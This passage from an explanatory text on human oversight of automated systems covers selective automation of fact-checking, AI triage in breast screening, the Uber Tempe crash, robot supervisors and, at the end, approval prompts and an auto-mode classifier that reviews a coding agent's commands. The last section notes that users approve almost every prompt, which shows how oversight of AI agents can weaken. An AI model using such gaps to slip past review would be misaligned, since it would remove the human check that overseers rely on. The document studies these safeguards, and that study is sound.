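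Double-counting may be one reason for the mixed record. A heat map that highlights a shadow the radiologist has already noticed gives her no new evidence about the patient, yet it can feel like confirmation. The heat map would be more useful if it made her realize that the AI's prediction rests on the same shadow, so that she gave the prediction less weight. The chest radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but this general knowledge was evidently not enough to prevent double-counting.

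### AI triage in breast screening

An AI can decide how many radiologists read a scan, instead of offering an opinion for the radiologist to weigh. European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women, and in one group an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and almost all the others went to one. If a tenth of scans get two readers, 1,000 scans need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

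Radiologists in the trial's AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, according to results published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false positives. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. For the follow-up, published in The Lancet in 2026, researchers therefore counted cancers that came to light between screenings, which screening has often missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was not worse.

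This division of work is more cautious than the one Agarwal and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays, because a person still reads every scan. However, the AI removes the most suspicious scans from the single readers' pile, so cancers there are even rarer than usual, and the low-prevalence experiments suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

The trial also doesn't show that using AI for triage works better than using it to give radiologists an opinion, since the radiologists could see the AI's risk scores and, for higher-risk scans, its marks on suspicious areas. Those marks may have helped them find some of the extra cancers, and the second reading of high-risk scans may have helped them find others. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third group of women whose scans the AI sorted the same way but whose radiologists never saw its scores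 or marks.

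## Fact-checkers and the choice of which cases to automate

In the Swedish screening trial, a person still read every scan. In a study of fact-checkers, Agarwal and colleagues tested selective automation, in which an AI decides some cases alone and a person decides the rest. The August 2026 version of their paper also gives a method for working out in advance which cases the AI should decide.

Participants judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database that annotators had built from Wikipedia pages. The researchers kept 41,969 statements, of which 65 per cent were true. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers then calibrated these estimates against the known answers so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements with a probability of 70 per cent were true.

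### Accuracy at each AI probability

Let x be the calibrated probability that a statement is true. Someone who always follows the AI will answer "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, and will be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person answers correctly when she has seen x and also uses whatever she knows or can find out. She improves on the AI if V(x) is higher than max(x, 1 − x) and makes the result worse if it is lower.

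The researchers estimated V in July 2024 with 1,501 people, recruited online to resemble the US adult population. Each person judged 30 statements and was shown the AI's probability and a link to a Google search for each one. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving more accurate probabilities of their own improved their chance of winning another $20. They learned the right answer after every statement. They spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement.

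Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73.3 per cent, but participants did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others.

| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw x, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

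People improved on the AI only when its probability was between 33 and 69 per cent. Outside that range, they would have done better to copy it. An ideal observer would never do worse than the AI, so people are misusing the evidence they have whenever their performance, V(x), is below the AI's, max(x, 1 − x).

### From the curve to a policy

A designer who knows V should let the AI decide a statement alone when max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x), and have a person decide it otherwise. The designer doesn't need to know why people do well or badly at a given x, because V already includes the effects of their knowledge, biases and effort.

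The designer must also choose whether to show people the exact probability, a vaguer message or nothing. The best choice depends on the shape of V. Suppose half the statements in a batch each have a 24 per cent probability of being true and the other half 81 per cent. People who see the exact figures will be right 76 per cent of the time, the average of 73 and 79. If they learn only that about 52 per cent of the batch is true, their accuracy will be V(0.52), or about 63 per cent.

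Exact figures lead to higher accuracy here than the blended figure because V is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. Accuracy with exact figures lies on the line, and accuracy with the blended figure lies on the curve. The estimated curve was approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity. People should therefore see the AI's exact probability for every statement they decide.

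The advantage of exact figures is tiny, however, for the uncertain statements that the AI passes on. If half have a probability of 50 per cent and half 65 per cent, people are right 64.5 per cent of the time with exact figures and about 64 per cent with the blended figure. The difference is small because V is nearly straight in this range.

V would not be convex if people stopped trying whenever the AI's prediction seemed fairly certain. A vaguer message could then lead to better decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which overall accuracy was higher when recruiters used a less precise AI.

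The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer arrived at it. A message of "50 per cent" must have the same effect whether the AI is unsure about every statement in the batch or certain that half are true and half are false. This assumption will not hold exactly if people also find the AI's easy statements easy, because they would then do better on the batch the AI is certain about. The researchers therefore needed to test their predictions on policies they had not yet tried.

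### Five policies, predicted and tested

In September 2024, they gave 2,000 new participants 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies in random order. The predictions in the table come from the first experiment. For the policies with automation, observed accuracy combines people's answers with the AI's calculated accuracy on the statements it handled alone.

| Policy | What people saw | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
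|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%, people decide the rest | The AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides below about 39% and above 68%, people decide the rest | Only that 57% of their statements were true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
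| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements were true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The largest miss was for people without help from the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is likely because people also find statements that are easy for the AI somewhat easier, which would make the method's central assumption slightly wrong. When they instead used a curve estimated from the second experiment, the prediction for that policy was 2.0 points too low. Neither miss changes the order of the policies.

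The best policy was 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with the AI's help, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so both the AI and the people contributed. But once the AI was deciding the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Any real benefit is probably well under one point.

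AI assistance helped much more when people had to decide every case, raising their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Three coarse probabilities worked as well as exact ones. An organisation that must have a person decide every case therefore has good reason to show the AI's prediction, while one that can automate the cases where the AI is confident could leave the prediction out of the rest and lose little.

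Selective automation also cut the time people spent by more than half. People who decided every statement with the AI's help took 45 seconds per statement. With selective automation, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement when they saw the AI's probability and 16 seconds when they didn't, counting the statements the AI decided alone.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical rule combining people's probability estimates with the AI's would be right 75.3 per cent of the time, barely more than the best policy they tested. Tailoring the policies to stronger and weaker participants raised predicted accuracy by half a percentage point at most.

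### Overconfidence in one's own evidence

The statistical rule also shows how much accuracy people lost by combining the evidence badly. It used only the AI's probability and people's own final estimates, both of which the participants knew. People who saw the AI's probability were wrong in 26.7 per cent of cases, and the rule would have been wrong in 24.7 per cent, a difference equal to 7.7 per cent of their errors. The true share of errors due to combining evidence badly is probably larger, because people may have had evidence that their final estimates didn't fully reflect.

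People can fall short of the AI in this way because they give its output too little weight or because they give their own evidence too much. Only the relative weight affects their true-or-false answers, so those answers can't distinguish the two errors, but their stated probabilities can. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. When they said one was definitely true, it was false 16 per cent of the time.

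The researchers measured the two faults by first estimating the strength of participants' own evidence from the answers of people who had no help from the AI. They then examined how far participants' estimates moved with that evidence and with the AI's probability. Correcting the weight participants gave their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the weight they gave the AI. An ideal observer would have gained 2.2 points.

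The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made the opposite mistake. In a model where the AI and a person's own evidence should each get a weight of 1, the radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and their own evidence about 0.9. The fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8 and their own evidence 1.6.

Suppose, for example, that true and false statements are equally common, the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 80 per cent, and the person's own evidence points to 30 per cent. If the two are independent, multiplying the odds gives the right answer: 4 × 3/7 = 1.71, or a 63 per cent chance that the statement is true. The fact-checkers' weights give odds of 4^0.8 × (3/7)^1.6 = 0.78, or 44 per cent, and the radiologists' weights give about 40 per cent, so both would wrongly lean towards "false".

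The fact-checker and the radiologist would need different training, though. Learning to give the AI its full weight would get the fact-checker to only 51 per cent, while learning to discount her own evidence properly would get her to 57 per cent. The radiologist would get to about 65 per cent by giving the AI its full weight. A warning that people underrate the AI would therefore help the radiologist much more than the fact-checker.

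Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. The two experiments can't establish this, because they also differed in the task, the AI and the feedback. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, so they may have learned how reliable the AI was, but they evidently learned less about how often they themselves were wrong. The researchers also planned this analysis only after the experiment, and assumed that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

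Reduced effort played a smaller part. People spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 per cent probability of being true. But showing people the probability lowered the accuracy of their own evidence by only 0.1 points on average, though by 2.7 points on the rare statements to which the AI gave a probability below 25 per cent.

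Another remedy is to exaggerate the AI's confidence so that people follow it more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best distortion would report every probability of 75 per cent or more as 100 per cent and every probability of 32 per cent or less as zero. Accuracy would rise to 74.7 per cent if people continued to take the figures at face value. Once they learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3 per cent, slightly below the 73.5 per cent predicted for undistorted figures.

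### The same people with a 2026 model

Because V describes how people respond to a probability, the researchers could use it to estimate what would happen with a better AI without running a new experiment. They obtained probabilities for 5,000 of the statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web search, the model was right 86.4 per cent of the time. The researchers predicted that if people decided every statement with its help, they would be right 83.0 per cent of the time.

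The best policy would still send 13.9 per cent of the statements to people, compared with 45.5 per cent under the best policy for GPT-4o. But this would raise accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points over the AI alone, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same statements. Most of the statements still sent to people lie near the edge of the range in which people do better than the AI, where people's advantage is small.

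Out of 1,000 statements, people would check 139 and produce three or four more correct answers. At about 45 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer would take roughly half an hour of human work. With GPT-4o, it would take about 15 minutes. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which V does not measure.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that people would do as well on the newer model's uncertain statements as they did on GPT-4o's. A statement that GPT-5.6 Sol can't settle with a web search is probably also hard for a person given a Google link and 45 seconds.

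The researchers examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database's official answer, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that share held for all the model's apparent errors, its real error rate would be about 5 per cent instead of 14. A sample of 20 is too small for a firm estimate, but a gain of 0.4 points is hard to interpret when the official answers may be wrong more often than that.

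### Twenty minutes of research

People might catch more errors if they had more than a minute for each case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time.

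After this work, participants were right 73 to 74 per cent of the time, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Half of them also had a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the points were likely to help.

Doing research usually made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't prevent this. An ideal observer may be misled on one question, but over many questions that the AI got wrong, further evidence should on average reduce her confidence in the AI's answers.

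Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who checks six claims in the AI's reasoning and finds five correct may feel reassured, even though the answer depends on the sixth. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test how people would have interpreted the same search results without first reading the AI's answer. Each participant also saw only about 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading sources online could have contributed to the rise.

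Ten other people did the same research without AI and were also right 73 per cent of the time, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. The AI may have brought both strong and weak researchers closer to its own level of accuracy, but a separately recruited group of ten is only weak evidence for this.

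In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with a language model. They were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model alone. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison and found no clear improvement overall.

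Such successes can also overstate people's ability to detect errors. Each participant had one question that the model initially answered wrong, and participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to agree with it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues had found that people working with a language model did better than either alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. One explanation is that people did best when they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest, which amounts to selective automation. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, and it gives them no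 way to recognise a wrong answer in an unfamiliar subject.

### Asking a person about part of a case

A designer can also divide a single case and ask a person to judge only the parts where their opinion will matter most. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) worked out a rule for choosing those parts and tested it on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of its evidence. The researchers aimed to predict the average overall score from human reviewers while consulting them on as few aspects as possible.

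In the simplest version of the rule, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

β² × (variance of the human score that the AI's scores can't predict),

where β is how much that unpredicted part affects the overall score. Suppose the unpredicted variance is 4 for the clarity of the writing and 1 for rigour, but β is 0.1 for clarity and 0.5 for rigour. Asking about clarity is then worth 0.04 and asking about rigour 0.25. The designer should ask about rigour, although the AI is a much poorer guide to what people think of the writing.

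With the AI's scores alone, predictions missed the reviewers' average by about 0.7 points. Adding one well-chosen human judgement reduced the error to below 0.55. With two GPT models, two or three human judgements were enough to match predictions based on all ten; with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, it took four or five. The rule most often selected rigour and originality for human judgement. Asking people about the aspects where they were likely to disagree most with the AI was less effective, as the formula would suggest.

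The savings in practice are uncertain. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human scores for individual aspects from complete reviews instead of asking reviewers for them, and they describe the test as an offline approximation. A reviewer who has to judge only rigour and originality must still read most of the paper, so asking two questions instead of ten will not save four-fifths of her time. The test also measured agreement with reviewers, who may be wrong about a paper.

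### Other workers, other costs

The range in which people improved on GPT-4o, from 33 to 69 per cent, comes from lay participants. Professional fact-checkers might do better than the AI over a wider range, so a news organisation would have to estimate V for its own staff. It could use past decisions if staff had seen the AI's exact probability each time. The statements were also politically neutral, and people who want a claim to be true may respond quite differently to the same probability.

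Estimating V requires a set of cases with known answers. Wikipedia statements mostly have them, but bail decisions and chest X-rays often don't. If the answer key contains the same mistakes the AI makes, the AI will look more accurate than it is and the policy will automate too much.

The AI's probabilities must also stay calibrated. Suppose that, on a new subject, only 60 per cent of the statements the AI rates 80 per cent likely to be true are in fact true. The policy would still let the AI accept all of them without human review. To discover the problem, a designer would have to send a random sample of automated cases to people, and could then recalibrate the AI once enough answers were known.

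The tested policies treat both errors as equally bad. If publishing a false statement is nine times as bad as rejecting a true one, then under the threshold rule the AI alone should accept a statement only when it puts the probability that the statement is true above 90 per cent. The AI's best choice has the greatest expected harm near that threshold, so a person could help most there, but the tested policy would have left all such statements to the AI.

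To redraw the boundaries when one kind of error is worse than the other, a designer would need to know how often people accept false statements and how often they reject true ones at each probability. V combines these two rates into one figure. The experiment's data include both rates, but participants earned the same 35 cents for either kind of correct answer, and they would probably have answered differently if they had known that one error was nine times worse.

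## Safety drivers and robot operators: when to take over the controls

The fact-checkers could take as long as they liked because their speed didn't matter. A safety driver in a self-driving test car is on the loop, so the car keeps moving while she decides, and a correct decision that comes a second late may be useless.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system, which was driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h) with one safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified her second by second.

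| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
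| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was impossible, and only harder braking than Uber allowed could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no warning during that second. When it ended, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would sound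 an alert and begin to slow gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34 per cent of the driving time on public roads looking towards the bottom of the centre console. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg.

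### The last useful moment

At the braking force that police thought possible on that road, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at its travelling speed. If the driver needed 1.5 seconds to recognise a hazard and start braking, she had to notice it at least 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. She was looking down at that point. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

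The estimate also implies a limit on how long a driver can safely look away. If Herzberg was visible when the radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, a driver could have looked away for at most three seconds and still stopped in time. A road hazard leaves much less room for error than the gauge in the engine-monitoring section, which shows a fault until someone reads it. However, it is uncertain how far away Herzberg was visible. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see considerably further than the video suggests.

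The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. Uber could have seen from its in-car video how often drivers looked away, but it rarely checked. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

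### A simple braking rule

The Volvo had its own emergency-braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with different speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down was sometimes enough to avoid her, because it gave her time to walk clear.

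Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. The main difference is that Volvo's would have braked immediately. When Uber's system detected the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left and needed about 21 to stop. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to engage, full braking from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20.

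The simulations probably show Volvo's system at its best. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that for most of its approach. Volvo simulated only a case in which braking was right, so the results don't show how often the system would brake needlessly.

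A single crash is also a poor basis for judging safety drivers in general, since it leaves out the collisions they prevented. But Uber could have used both a driver and a rule that brakes when something is in the way, because boredom doesn't affect the rule and a driver can recognise a hazard that the sensors misread. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system switched on and let its own system brake to make a collision less severe. It also brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, though by then its engineers knew exactly which case the software had to handle.

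### Looking at a hazard without acting

The Tempe driver might have prevented the crash if she had been watching the road, but watching is not always enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested this with Volvo drivers on a test track. Participants supervised a car that drove itself very reliably behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the participant had to brake or steer to avoid.

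Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these collisions either. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be from 19 to 39 per cent, though even 19 per cent is high for drivers who could see the object.

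Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not realise they had to act, presumably because they expected the car to handle it as it had handled everything else.

Safety drivers are tempted to wait and see what the car will do because the evidence that it has failed comes so late. Suppose a car handles 99 of every 100 obstacles, and when it does, it is equally likely to start braking at any moment between four and two seconds before impact. The driver needs 2.6 seconds to stop, as in Tempe. If the car has not braked with 2.6 seconds left, the chance that it has failed is still only 3 per cent, because in 30 per cent of the successful cases it would not have started braking yet. Under the threshold rule, she should brake, since a crash is much more than 30 times as bad as a needless stop. If she waits until two seconds before impact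 and the car still has not braked, she will know that it has failed, but she will no longer be able to stop in time.

Waiting usually does no harm, so the habit is hard to break. In another test-track experiment, 36 people were in a car that braked for a box or steered around it without their help. They glanced at the box and mostly did not intervene.

The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* also suggests that supervising an automated car delays drivers' actions more than their first look at a hazard. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers took their first relevant action later than in manual driving, with less time left before a collision. The timing of their first look at the hazard differed significantly in only one comparison, and the researchers suspect that difference was due to chance.

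People do better when something obvious prompts them. In an older experiment by de Winter and Stanton, participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead. They often didn't react when the automation failed at low speed, perhaps because a slow car gives little sign that anything has gone wrong.

A timely warning can provide such a prompt. In simulator tests, drivers warned either five or seven seconds before an obstacle could take over within a couple of seconds, but those given the shorter warning braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Warnings only help when the car recognises that it needs the driver, and Uber's system did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

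### What driver monitoring measures

Some cars use the force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's driver assistance said the car beeped and switched the assistance off when they forgot to nudge the wheel. For one user, this happened while listening to music or talking on the phone. Others said they sometimes switched the system off by accident while trying to show that their hands were on the wheel.

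A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, and even a driver who is watching the road may not understand what she must do. Monitoring drivers might still have helped in Tempe, where the driver looked down for seconds at a time, but it would have helped much less with the Volvo drivers who were already looking at the object. Switching off the assistance also gives control to someone the car has just classified as inattentive. An alternative is to let the person drive and have the car intervene when a collision is imminent, as Volvo's emergency braking does.

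### Novice and experienced robot operators

Researchers can work out whether taking over a simulated robot was worthwhile by letting it continue from the same position with and without help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, did this with 27 people: 11 novices, 11 intermediate operators and five experienced ones. Each supervised a robot exploring four tunnel systems to cover as much ground as possible. Participants could step in once per run by marking the robot's next destination on the map. Until then, everyone watched the same recorded run, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done after each intervention.

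Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. Experienced operators usually gave the robot time to solve a problem by itself. The robot covered more ground after intermediate and experienced operators intervened than it did alone, but it did not do significantly better after novices intervened.

The robot did better alone in one of the four scenarios. It made steady progress until late in the run, when it reached a junction and took a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Many of the others had probably used their single intervention on the robot earlier, when it needed no help.

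Novices may have done worse more because of where they sent the robot than because of their timing. Experienced operators directed it away from trouble, while novices and intermediate operators often pointed it in an unhelpful direction and in one scenario sent it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. Novices were still about as confident as experienced operators. Only 19 people rated their confidence, with novices at 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediate operators at 4.2.

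The threshold rule in the first section assumed that an intervention always works. If it works only a fraction s of the time and otherwise makes no difference, stepping in prevents s × M of harm on average when the system is failing. The supervisor should then step in when

p > F / (F + s × M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless intervention, an operator whose corrections always work should step in when the chance of failure is above 9 per cent. If her corrections work only half the time, she should wait until that chance is above 17 per cent. Novices were quicker to step in than experienced operators, although they should have been slower because their corrections work less often.

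The differences between the groups are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The study included only five experienced operators, and the statistical tests appear to treat each person's four runs as coming from four different people. The limit of one intervention prevented anyone from correcting a bad one, which real operators can often do.

### Stalled progress as a cue

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined what prompts people to step in. Eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, and could take over with a hand controller. The researchers trained a separate program to do each task well and used it to estimate the value of every position the arm reached. Positions fewer steps from success have a higher value. The researchers could then score each action by the value it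 led to, and measure progress as the rise in value over the last few steps.

The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but progress had usually stalled or reversed. People seemed to respond to a lack of progress over several steps rather than to a single bad move.

The researchers turned this into a simple rule that predicts a takeover when recent progress falls below a set level. In data they had not used to fit it, the rule predicted 61 per cent of the moments when people intervened. Only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were right, about twice the rate for random guesses. The rule's d′ was about 0.9, compared with 0.3 for a rule based on how bad the robot's current action was. Stalled progress was therefore a better cue, but it still left much of people's timing unexplained. The researchers had also told participants to step in when the robot was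 failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect those instructions.

Their corrections were often poor. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. After a typical correction, the robot was about three times as many steps from the goal as it would have been after the best action. Thirty per cent of whole takeovers, measured from when a person took control until they gave it back, left the robot further from success than before.

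These scores may be somewhat unfair to the participants. A person may have had a good plan but struggled to carry it out with a controller that allowed only a few kinds of movement. Participants could often do the task in more than one way, such as by grasping an object from the left or the right, and the scoring program may have scored a method too low if it rarely used that method itself. Even so, a supervisor who correctly judges that the robot is stuck may not know how to free it, or may not be able to with the controls she has.

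Stalled progress is a useful signal because a supervisor can see it without knowing what the robot should do next. But almost any robot pauses now and then, so she has to wait to see whether a stall ends on its own. Suppose that 70 of every 100 stalls end without help and the other 30 never do. Of the 70, half of those still going end in each ten-second period.

| Time since the robot stalled | Chance that it will never recover alone |
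|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 46% |
| 20 seconds | 63% |
| 30 seconds | 77% |

One intermediate operator in the tunnel study used a similar rule, waiting 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered on its own. Such a wait usually wastes only time with a tunnel robot, as with many software agents, but it could be fatal in a car.

Some systems fail without stalling. Uber's car was moving smoothly along its route until it hit Herzberg. The tunnel robot kept moving when it chose the wrong branch, which may be why so few people corrected it. A supervisor who relies on stalls as the cue to take over will tend to miss such failures.

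Because human corrections are unreliable, Teegavarapu and colleagues designed a training method that treats them as suggestions. The robot gets a small bonus for trying what the person did, but the final policy depends on what completes the task. In a test, a two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts. It never succeeded when trained with an otherwise similar method that lacked the bonus. The supervisor also took over 17 times during training, compared with 36 under the other method, though this comparison is based on one training run for each.

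### Robots that ask for help

A robot can reduce how much its supervisor has to watch it by asking for help. In the tunnel study by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, almost all participants were willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred being asked to deciding for themselves when it needed help.

The simplest method is to send an alert whenever the robot stalls. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, compared this with a method that also learns when help is likely to be useful. They trained it on simulated runs to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after a person intervened. It tended to ask for help when it predicted little progress alone and a lot after an intervention.

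Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. In each of three ten-minute sessions, they also checked pictures of objects the robot had detected. The simple alerts came when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| | No alerts | Alerts when the robot stalled | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
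| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored 19 per cent more ground than without alerts and 14 per cent more than with simple ones. Supervisors also found the work less demanding. The simple alerts increased the area explored by only about 5 per cent, although they used much the same cue as people do. The learned alerts presumably did better because they came when a supervisor could help. However, supervisors rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful.

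When a robot makes progress after an alert, it might have recovered without the person's help. Jiang and colleagues tested this in simulation by replaying 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, but the simulated helpers always responded at once, which real supervisors can't do when they have other work.

As with other alarms, a supervisor may come to assume that all is well when there is no alert, and miss a failure the robot hasn't detected. The outdoor experiment measured how much ground the robot covered, so it can't show whether people became worse at noticing such failures.

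## Programmers approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Because a bad command can delete work, publish a password or break a service that customers are using, many agents show a permission prompt first. The programmer is in the loop because the command runs only if she approves it. The agent usually asks by category of action, whether or not anything seems wrong, whereas the exploring robot with learned alerts asked for help when it predicted that a person could improve its progress.

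Most of the data on approval prompts come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans, and published its evidence at the same time.

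### Why users approve almost everything

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gave an earlier figure of 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through prompts without reading them. That may be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users who refuse 3 per cent would refuse at least 29 harmless commands in every 1,000, perhaps because they prefer another method.

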